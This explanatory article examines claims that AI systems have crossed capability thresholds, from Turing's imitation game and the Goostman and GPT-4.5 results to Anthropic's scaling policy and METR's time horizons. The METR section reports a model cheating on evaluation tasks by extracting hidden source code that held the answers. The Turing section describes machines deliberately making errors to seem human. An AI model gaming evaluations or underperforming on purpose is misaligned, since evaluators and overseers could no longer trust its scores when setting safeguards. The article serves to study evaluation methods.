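# Claims that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, from the Turing test to frontier safety evaluations

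## What a threshold claim consists of, and what Turing proposed

The Turing test, described by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, assesses whether a machine can converse in writing so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Since the 1970s, researchers, contest organisers and journalists have announced several times that a program had passed it or come close. Each announcement is a threshold claim, which is a public statement that a named AI system has, or has not, reached a stated level of ability. AI companies now make threshold claims with higher stakes. For instance, a company may state whether its new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and its precautions depend on the answer.

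Any threshold claim has five parts:

1. The system as tested. This means the version of the program, the instructions it ran under and any tools it had, as well as its name.
2. The task: what the system had to do, under which rules, for how long and in front of whom.
3. The pass mark, which is the score that counts as a pass.
4. The comparison. A score means little until it stands next to another one, such as the score people get on the same test, or the score that guessing would produce.
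5. The conclusion drawn, which can be as modest as "this program fooled some judges" or as large as "this machine thinks".

Headlines usually report only part of a threshold claim. For example, the claim that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test comes from an experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Interrogators chatted by text for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a real person at the same time. The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, and the interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. One critic might accept the 73% figure but deny that it shows intelligence. Another might object to the instructions or the five-minute limit, but would accept the conclusion if the test had been harder.

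Disputes over threshold claims are nearly always about one of these five parts. It helps to identify which one, because two people who both say "it didn't really pass" may be objecting to different parts. Claims that a system failed can be disputed in the same way, since a poor score may come from bad instructions or an unreachable pass mark.

### The question of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing starts with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaces it with a game. He says that answering the question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll.

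The game has three players. A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C types questions and receives typed answers, which keeps C from judging by voice, and at the end must say which of the two is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly. When C asks about the length of his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help C. Turing thinks she will probably do best by telling the truth, although typing that she is the real woman helps little because the man can type the same.

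Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

So the question compares two error rates. Turing gives no numbers. Suppose, for example, that men mislead the interrogator in 40 games out of 100. A machine that does so in 25 would fall short, but it would have beaten the men if they had succeeded in only 20. An experimenter who took the question literally would have to run the man-woman games first, with the same kind of interrogators, and use the men's success rate as the pass mark.

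In Turing's game, the machine has to match another impostor, a man pretending to be a woman. In most modern tests it has to match a person who has nothing to fake, which means winning half the games. That is probably harder, since a man posing as a woman would presumably lose to a real woman more often than not. Experiments that compare a machine with a human impostor are rare. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran a small one in which acquaintances of one of the researchers had to pick out that person's messages. In ten rounds both candidates were impostors, a language model and a friend. The judges chose the model in seven of them, but ten rounds are too few to rule out chance.

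Turing's text does not settle who plays B once the machine joins the game. At first B still seems to be the woman, so the machine has to imitate a woman. Some pages later he restates the question with a man as B. In *Machines will think*, a doctoral thesis on the 1950 paper, Gonçalves (2020) counts four successive versions of the question that replaces "Can machines think?". Supporters of the test tend to favour the version with a man as B and to read "man" as "human being", which gives the familiar contest between human and computer. Gonçalves finds this reading strained, since Turing had been talking about men and women all along, and concludes that the game is a thought experiment and that Turing never meant to specify one particular experiment.

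In his paper, Turing imagines a reader asking why nobody tries the game straight away, with a number of interrogators and some statistics. He replies that he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. This exchange is about as close as the paper comes to a protocol, and it leaves out the number of interrogators, the number of games and the length of each game. There are therefore no official rules that could settle a modern dispute. But Turing does specify a comparison with a human player, from the first page, so an experiment without one omits part of what he proposed.

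Turing also considers the objection that the game is unfair to machines. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man who pretended to be a computer, and a machine might similarly think in its own way but fail to pass for a human. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success would therefore be some evidence that a machine can think, but failure would settle little.

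Turing expected a machine to hide some of its ability in the game. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, he says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. A chatbot that wins by acting ignorant is therefore playing by Turing's rules, though its win may be a fair reason to criticize the game.

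### The prediction about the year 2000

The numbers that people associate with the Turing test come from the passage where Turing states his own beliefs before answering objections. He predicts that in about fifty years people will be able to program computers to play the game well enough that an average interrogator, given five minutes for questions, will tell the two hidden parties apart at most 70% of the time. He gives the computers' storage capacity as about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is about six thousand times the figure he gives for the Manchester computer of his day.

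An interrogator with a 70% chance of being right is wrong 30% of the time, while one who flips a coin between the two hidden parties is wrong half the time. The machine in the prediction therefore still loses more than twice as often as it wins. Turing was forecasting that machines would play the game well by a certain date. He did not say that a machine at 30% had passed anything, and he did not tie the figure to the question of whether machines think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion" in the next sentence. He also made a forecast about language, predicting that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

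Wellyanto and colleagues make the same distinction between the prediction and the criterion, and Gonçalves treats the forecast as a simplified form of the game, chosen so that events could prove it right or wrong. Turing gives no reason for choosing 70% or five minutes. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, guesses that he wanted a reasonably challenging goal for a task that already looked hard enough, and takes 50% as the mark of a machine that people cannot distinguish from a human. This guess is plausible but unconfirmed, and there is no stronger basis for a pass mark of 30%.

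### The jury of 1952

Turing described the test again on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Archive has a typescript of it, titled *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*. In this version, a jury questions a single hidden party, which sends back typewritten answers from a distant room. The jurors "should not be expert about machines", as Gonçalves quotes him, and the machine passes if it deceives "a considerable proportion" of them. Each jury judges a number of times, and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. Turing included that last rule, which Kabbach quotes, to stop jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking.

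Turing's later version of the test, with a jury, has neither the 70% figure nor the five-minute limit. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes that the jury may ask anything and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Proudfoot uses this remark against the popular story that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. Gonçalves warns against treating the two dates as one forecast that slipped by half a century, because the five-minute game and the unrestricted jury are different tests. The warning is sound, and it also refutes the popular story, since the forecast for 2000 concerned only the five-minute game.

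Turing was also modest about what passing the test would show. He suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines, and said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was near enough for the discussion.

Experimenters still use the formats described in these two texts. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is which. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one hidden party and must say whether it is human or machine. Turing had already mentioned the two-party form in 1950, as the game "with the player B omitted", and likened it to an oral examination.

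The choice of format changes what a score means. In a three-party test, the interrogator must name exactly one human, so anyone who picks the machine also rejects a real person. This is true of trusting and suspicious interrogators alike. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator can call everybody human, which gives even a very bad program a perfect score. Testers can address this by including real people among the hidden parties and reporting how often interrogators believe them. Turing's jury rule includes real people, but he doesn't mention comparing the machine's score with theirs, and in that respect the radio version is weaker than his 1950 question.

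### From PARRY to GPT-4.5

The best-known announcements and contests since then run as follows.

- 1972: The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and reported that psychiatrists could not reliably tell it from real patients.
- From 1991: The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest, rewarded whichever program its judges found most human-like, however few of them it fooled.
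- 2011: Voters at a festival in Guwahati, India, rated the chatbot Cleverbot human more often than not, and press reports called that a pass.
- 2014: Eugene Goostman, a chatbot in the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London, which OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* presents as the first pass and Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, as no pass at all.
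- 2023: More than 1.5 million people played Human or Not, an online game of two-minute chats, and by the account of Wellyanto and colleagues they recognised a bot in only 60% of the games that had one.
- 2024: Jones and Bergen reported that interrogators in a two-party test took GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for a human 54% of the time.
- 2025 and 2026: The same two researchers released the GPT-4.5 result as a preprint in March 2025, and it reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 under a more exact title, which UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives as *Large Language Models Pass a Standard Three-Party Turing Test*.

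### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

More depends on the threshold claims in a developer's safety framework than on whether Eugene Goostman really passed. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. An early example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy is built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic tests a model, judges whether the results put it over a threshold, and if so moves to a stricter standard. In its October 2024 description, one such standard covers security, chiefly protecting the model against theft, and another covers deployment, with measures such as automatic filters that block help with biological or chemical weapons. The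 thresholds are described in words, so their meaning can need clarifying. One concerns AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one, and in April 2026 Anthropic had to explain that this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities advance, not doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic also rewrote the policy in February 2026, adding published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company that built the model therefore sets the thresholds, judges whether the model has crossed them, and can change them, whereas Turing left the verdict to a jury of outsiders.

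## The pass mark: who sets it, and when

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test, using a pass mark the university had chosen itself. Under the rule in its announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute typed conversations. Goostman scored 33%. The university called this a milestone "set by Alan Turing", but Turing had offered the 30% figure only as a forecast.

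### Ten judges out of thirty

Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, and the researcher Huma Shah organised the test, which took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June. According to their event blog, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five programs took part in 150 games. In each game a judge chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at once. Every judge met each program once, so each program played 30 games. John Barnden of the University of Birmingham was the independent adjudicator.

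Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 19% to 51%. A program that fooled a quarter of judges in the long run would still fool ten or more in about one contest out of five, and with five programs competing, there were several chances for one to pass by luck. The pass mark was more than 30%, so if one more judge had identified Goostman as a machine, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. The runner-up, a chatbot called Elbot, fooled eight judges.

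The following year, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) printed the ten conversations with the judges' verdicts. The score sheet let judges mark each hidden party as human, machine or unsure. Six of the ten judges marked Goostman as human, and the other four were unsure. The university had said that Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, but the correct figure was six out of 30, or 20%, well below the university's pass mark.

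Warwick and Shah defend the 33% by citing the wording of Turing's forecast, which concerns the interrogator's chance of "making the right identification". A judge who answers "unsure" has not made one. They add that if a right identification means getting both parties right, the score rises to 13 out of 30, or 43%, because three other judges recognised Goostman as a machine but did not recognise the person beside it as human. This is a fair reading of Turing's sentence, but it differs from the rule in the announcement, and the two rules give opposite results on the same 30 score sheets.

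The 30% figure was probably not chosen to suit Goostman. Warwick and Shah had been running such tests since 2008, and they say 2014 was the first time in their studies that a machine broke "the 30% barrier".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the announcement premature two days after it came out. He objected to the five-minute limit and to the persona of a Ukrainian boy. After chatting with Goostman, he also complained that it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. Kurzweil had some reason to want the claim to be true, because he had a public bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and people were already congratulating him on winning it.

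The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the 30 judges, also criticised the test in Communications of the ACM, calling it too vague and outdated to be scientific, but accepted that Turing had proposed the 30% criterion. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objecting that the organisers turned Turing's prediction into a scoring rule. This objection is the most serious, because it would hold even if Goostman had fooled 10,000 of 30,000 judges. The organisers later conceded on Cambridge University Press's blog that the test had not been passed "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

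### The rival marks

The most common alternative to 30% is 50% in a three-party test, the score that guessing would produce. The Loebner Prize reserved a silver medal for a program that fooled half the judges, and according to Temtsin and colleagues no program ever earned it. Jones and Bergen used a version of this mark for GPT-4.5. Restrepo Echavarría also used one in a 2025 paper, and concluded that ChatGPT-4 had failed after the interrogator identified it in nine games out of ten.

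Goostman's score can't be converted exactly to this scale, because its judges did not have to choose between the two parties. If each judge had picked whichever party they marked as more human, Goostman would have won three games and lost 20, with seven ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives a win rate of about 22%.

Another possible mark is the rate at which interrogators judge real people to be human. An earlier paper by Jones and Bergen, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), treats this as the stricter standard, since interrogators in its two-party test judged real people to be human more often than chance. Some versions of GPT-4 in that experiment beat the 30% mark, but none was judged human as often as the real people were, so the same data could have been reported as a pass or a failure, depending on the mark chosen.

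The philosopher Jack Copeland takes Turing's original question literally, which makes the men's success rate in the man-woman game the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues followed Copeland's reading and ran that game to measure the rate. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57%, which is more often than one would expect when men pretending to be women face real women. With only 37 games, the result is also compatible with 50%, so for now the literal reading gives about the same pass mark as chance. The model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, fell far below either mark, misleading one interrogator in 37.

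The choice of pass mark matters more for the three-party results that Jones and Bergen published in 2025. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* gives the win rates of all four systems, including Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table lists these rates beside Goostman's official score.

| System | Score | More than 30% | At least 50% | At least 57% |
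|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | pass | pass | pass |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 56% | pass | pass | fail |
| Eugene Goostman | 33% | pass | fail | fail |
| ELIZA | 23% | fail | fail | fail |
| GPT-4o | 21% | fail | fail | fail |

The one-point miss by LLaMA means very little, since the 57% comes from another laboratory with other interrogators and is itself uncertain.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never outperform humans on this test, so the best possible score is 50%. By that standard, GPT-4.5 scored too high and LLaMA did better. The argument makes sense if the aim is for machine and human to be indistinguishable. Interrogators who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time are detecting some difference, and anyone who knew this could reverse their verdicts and be right 73% of the time. But under Turing's original comparison of error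 rates, it would be odd to fail a machine because interrogators went wrong more often.

### Absolute and relative criteria

In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a reply to Restrepo Echavarría, Giunti (2025) sorts pass marks into two kinds. An absolute criterion is a fixed number, such as 50% in the three-party test. A relative criterion measures how close the machine comes to human performance.

The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let *m* be the probability that an interrogator takes the machine for a human, and *h* the probability that an interrogator takes the real person for a human. Then:

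- the absolute criterion is *m* = 1/2;
- the relative criterion is *m* = *h*, and when a machine falls short, *h* − *m* shows by how much.

In a three-party test, an interrogator who picks the machine has rejected the person, so *h* = 1 − *m*. Substituting this into *m* = *h* gives *m* = 1/2, so the two criteria always agree. In a two-party test, *m* and *h* come from separate conversations, so one does not determine the other. If interrogators believe real people 70% of the time, a machine at 50% meets the absolute criterion but misses the relative one by 20 points. If they believe them only 40% of the time, a machine at 40% meets the relative criterion but misses the absolute one.

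Whether 50% is the right pass mark depends on the test's format. It is a natural mark for three-party tests with a forced choice. In a two-party test it is only a convention, and the relative criterion is better because it adjusts for how trusting the interrogators were.

The Royal Society test had three parties but no forced choice, so the relative criterion is the better one there too. According to Warwick and Shah's paper, judges marked the person beside Goostman as human in 23 of 30 games (77%) and Goostman as human in 20%, so Goostman fell short by 57 points. Counting unsure verdicts as human for both raises the person's score to 83% and Goostman's to 33%, which narrows the gap only to 50 points.

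### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil made his bet in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Both men wanted to win, so they had to agree on a pass mark before either knew what machines would be able to do. They published the rules as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

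A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat and those two members choose the third. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge then interviews all four candidates, the computer and the three foils, by text for two hours each, which adds up to 24 hours of conversation. To pass, the computer must do two things:

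1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The first condition is close to an absolute criterion, and the second is a relative one. The second matters because trusting judges might call every candidate human, but their ranking would still show whether they found the computer less convincing than the people.

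The rules still have weaknesses. With only three judges, a machine that could fool any given judge 30% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy the first condition in about 22% of attempts, and Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them. A perfect imitation could fail the second condition by bad luck if two of the three foils came out ahead of it. The rules also require at least three trials per session without saying how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide that, preferably before the first interview.

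The bet was still undecided in October 2025, when forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a pass at 85%. They were answering a question that Barnett (2020) had posted there, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029.

GPT-4.5's 73% does not settle the bet in Kurzweil's favour, because it came from five-minute games. More than twenty years earlier, he and Kapor had agreed in writing on two hours, so Kapor does not need to argue that five minutes is too short.

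### The success rate in METR's time horizons

AI evaluations have pass marks too, and one of the most widely quoted comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model is usually much faster. The headline figure uses a 50% success rate.

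METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from its length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The model's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

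A stricter success rate gives a much shorter horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 led at 50% with 1 hour 50 minutes, but OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus led at 80% with 20 minutes each.

The two horizons come from one curve. If *T* is the 50% horizon and *k* is a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate *p* is

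*T* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>

GPT-5's two figures imply a *k* of about 0.8. With that value, the same test results give a horizon of about twelve and a half hours at 20% success and about half a minute at 99%. METR would not vouch for either horizon, because it has too few tasks to estimate the ends of the curve reliably, but they show how much a headline like "AI can now do two-hour tasks" depends on the success rate.

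METR chose 50% mainly for statistical reasons. It is the easiest level to estimate robustly, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A January note from METR (2026) on the measure's limitations, by one of the original paper's lead researchers, gives more detail. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The whole collection has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, according to a later note from METR (2026). The January note describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought" that served as a check on robustness. It is not fully independent of the 50% figure, because the curve is so simple that better results on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

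METR also cares more about the trend than about any one model's score, and the trend hardly depends on the success rate chosen. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. But the 80% horizon was two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so if a model could do tasks of a given length half the time, a successor would be able to do them 80% of the time about 14 months later.

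These are good reasons for using 50% in a research measure that tracks progress, but weaker ones for using it in a safety threshold, where a 14-month difference could determine whether a company must strengthen its safeguards. The right success rate for a safety threshold depends on the danger. According to METR's January note, some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. An attacker who can try repeatedly and see which attempt worked may need far less than 50%.

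The shape of the curve is another choice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

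More recently, the definition of a success has mattered more than the success rate. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71. The Goostman headline similarly depended on how the testers scored the four unsure verdicts. METR handled the problem better by publishing all three figures at once, saying which one followed its standing rule, and declining to call any of them a robust measurement.

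Measuring AI capabilities is becoming more difficult. METR warns on its website that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Changing the mark after the result

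Each side in these disputes accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Testers can look at a score and then choose a rule that makes it a pass, while critics can accept a test until a machine passes it and then ask for more.

The dates help show which complaints are fair. In Goostman's case, the 30% mark came before the result, but the university's announcement did not mention that "unsure" counted as a success. Warwick and Shah's 2015 paper was the first to present the results, so a reader in June 2014 could not have known that this rule existed, let alone whether it predated the score. Kurzweil was not moving the goalposts when he rejected Goostman's pass, because he was holding it to the sort of test he had agreed to in 2002. Temtsin and colleagues were not moving them either when they used the man-woman game, because Copeland had set out that reading by 2000. The argument that 50% is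 also a ceiling looks more suspicious because it appeared in May 2025, two months after GPT-4.5 had scored 73%. It could still be correct, but its timing is a reason to examine it closely.

Sometimes a mark ought to change. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules allow a change if the rules contradict themselves, defeat Turing's purpose of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or cannot be carried out. The two men must agree to the change or, if either is unavailable, the committee decides. An unwelcome result is not one of the grounds, but a result can still reveal a fault in the mark. ELIZA's 23% suggests that 30% is too low to mean much, since a very simple program from the 1960s gets most of the way there. Raising the mark for that reason would be legitimate, provided that the new one applied to every system, including those that the person proposing it wants to pass.

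Reporting results under both the old and new rules also helps. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January, it published old and new estimates together, and combining the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models left the doubling time unchanged at 196 days. In March it corrected a calculation error and listed the correction on its website. AI companies could likewise judge a model under both the old and new wording when they revise a capability threshold. If Anthropic had done this for its latest model when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, outsiders could have seen whether the revision changed the verdict.

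## What the score is compared with: base rates, human baselines and null results

Turing compared the machine with a human player, but many testers compare its score with 50% instead. The two comparisons gave opposite results in a two-party test reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a hundred served as witnesses, the hidden parties in the test. Each of the others questioned one witness, human or machine, for up to five minutes. These interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, which is above 50% but below the 67% for real people. They judged ELIZA human in 22%.

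Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 of 100 games. That looks like a pass when compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which falls within the score's 95% interval of 44% to 63%. But interrogators judged 68 of 101 real people (67%) to be human, which is 13 points higher. Jones and Bergen report that gap as statistically significant, though a simple comparison of the counts is less clear-cut, because luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

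A year earlier, the same two researchers had obtained almost the same numbers and drawn the opposite conclusion. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports 49.7% for the best version of GPT-4 and 66% for people. It describes GPT-4 as falling short of the human baseline, the score people get on the same test under the same conditions. For the 2024 study they preregistered the 50% mark, which means they published it with their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. But they reused the best prompt from the first study with small changes, so they had good reason to expect a score near 50%. They also correctly predicted that people would beat GPT-4. The conference version, published under the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), claims a pass only "on some interpretations".

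### Why 54% was not chance

A machine that nobody could tell apart from people would have scored about 67% in this study, as the real people did.

Signal detection theory makes this more precise. Psychologists use it to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Suppose that each conversation leaves the interrogator with an impression of how human the witness seemed, and that these impressions follow a bell curve for each kind of witness. The interrogator answers "human" whenever the impression clears some bar. Then:

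- Real people cleared the bar 67% of the time, which puts the bar 0.44 standard deviations below their average.
- GPT-4 cleared it 54% of the time, which puts the bar 0.10 standard deviations below GPT-4's average.
- The average person therefore seemed 0.34 standard deviations more human than GPT-4.

The gap is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*m*), where *h* and *m* are again the rates for people and the machine, and *z* turns each rate into a distance on the bell curve.

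How far GPT-4's score of 54% falls short of people's depends on how often interrogators judged real people human. The gap would have been zero if that rate had also been 54%, and about as large as ELIZA's actual gap if it had been 90%.

The gap also gives a rough estimate of how GPT-4 would have done in a three-party test, where the interrogator compares two impressions. The machine's expected win rate is Φ(−*d′*/√2), where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve back into a percentage. This comes to about 40% for GPT-4 and 20% for ELIZA. ELIZA scored 23% in a real three-party test a year later, so the estimate is at least reasonable.

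### How many of the witnesses are human

How readily people answer "human" depends partly on the share of witnesses they expect to be human (the base rate). In the 2024 study, only 101 of the 402 games (25%) had a human witness. The instructions told interrogators that they would meet either a human or an AI, and they answered "human" in about 48% of games, nearly twice the true share. If they had known the true share, they would probably have been stricter. If they had been just strict enough to accept real people half the time, GPT-4 would have scored about 37% on the same conversations, by the same calculation.

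Base rates can also make overall accuracy misleading. Jones, Rathi and their colleagues repeated the two-party test with students and a newer model, GPT-4o, which with one prompt was judged human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones report that the students played 616 games, 395 of them with a machine, and gave the right verdict 64% of the time. Answering "AI" in every game would have been just as accurate. The students did have some skill, since they judged 71% of the people to be human but only 40% of the machines. The 40% is an average over ELIZA and nine GPT-4o prompts, most of which did worse than the one that reached 77%.

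*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10 million guesses from the first month of the online game of the same name. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, 60% when the partner was a bot and 73% when it was another person. A later account, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, gives the figure for bots as 62% and adds that the game's makers concluded that their model had passed the Turing test. The makers claimed less, writing that Turing's forecast had been "partially borne out".

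The three percentages can all be right only if people had a human partner in roughly 62% of games, though rounding allows anything from 54% to 69%. A player who always answered "human" would therefore have been right about 62% of the time, so 68% is only a modest improvement. The 60% against bots is further above chance than Jannai and his colleagues suggest when they call it "not much higher than chance". Players answered "human" in about 60% of all games, and someone who guessed blindly at that rate would have identified only 40% of the bots.

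Some players pretended to be bots for fun, which might have lowered the human baseline and made the real bots look better. The effect was probably small, because in a sample of 100,000 conversations, people who used stock AI phrases were still judged human 75% of the time, slightly more often than the average player.

The table compares these two-party results. The last column is the estimate from signal detection theory and assumes that the bell-curve model holds.

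| Machine | Judged human | Real people judged human | Estimated three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | 67% | 20% |
| Bots in Human or Not, 2023 | 40% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 40% |
| GPT-4o with students | 77% | 71% | 55% |

The claim that Cleverbot passed the Turing test in 2011 also rested on a majority of "human" votes. That majority amounts to a pass only if the same voters judged the real people they saw to be human at about the same rate.

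Testers still treat 50% as the chance score when judges hear one party at a time. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk aloud, has people listen to recorded dialogues and judge whether one speaker is human. If they judge a system human more than 50% of the time, it takes this as a sign that they cannot tell the system from a person, citing Jones and Bergen's 2024 study for the rule. How often listeners judge real human speakers to be human would be a better baseline.

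### One human and one machine in every game

In each game of a three-party test, the interrogator has to tell one human from one machine. This fixes the base rate, so guessing gives a score of 50% however trusting the interrogators are. Interrogators can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with their own idea of how people talk.

The format seems to make a large difference. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes trials of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats. When instructed to imitate a person, the model fooled people in 23 of 41 two-party games (56%) but in only 9 of 31 three-party games (29%). The three-party games were also longer and paid a bonus for correct answers, so not all of the drop is due to the format. The two-party games had no human witnesses, so there is no human baseline for the 56%.

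*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known three-party result, 73% for GPT-4.5, from two preregistered studies with five-minute games. The first used 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, and the second repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen, then said which one was human, how confident the choice was and what the reasons were. Over their four rounds, interrogators met four kinds of machine:

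- GPT-4.5 with a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang;
- LLaMA-3.1-405B with the same persona;
- one of those two models without the persona;
- a weak system for comparison, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona.

The two studies produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA both lost most of their games without the persona. The next table breaks down the overall win rates by group, with 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

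| System | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107: 69% (60–77%) | 111 of 147: 76% (68–82%) |
| LLaMA, persona | 49 of 108: 45% (36–55%) | 90 of 139: 65% (57–72%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60: 18% (11–30%) | 20 of 73: 27% (18–39%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54: 17% (9–29%) | 18 of 71: 25% (17–37%) |

LLaMA's overall win rate of 56% describes neither group well. The model won slightly less than half its games with students and nearly two in three with Prolific workers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. UC San Diego called the 56% "statistically indistinguishable" from the human score, but its difference from 50% is borderline significant, and the Prolific result is clearly above 50%. An average near 50% can come from combining a group that tends to spot the machine with one that tends to choose it over the real person.

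### The difficulty of proving no difference

Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis was that interrogators would be no better than chance at telling the persona-prompted models from people. They counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A model can also pass such a test because the study is too small to detect a real difference.

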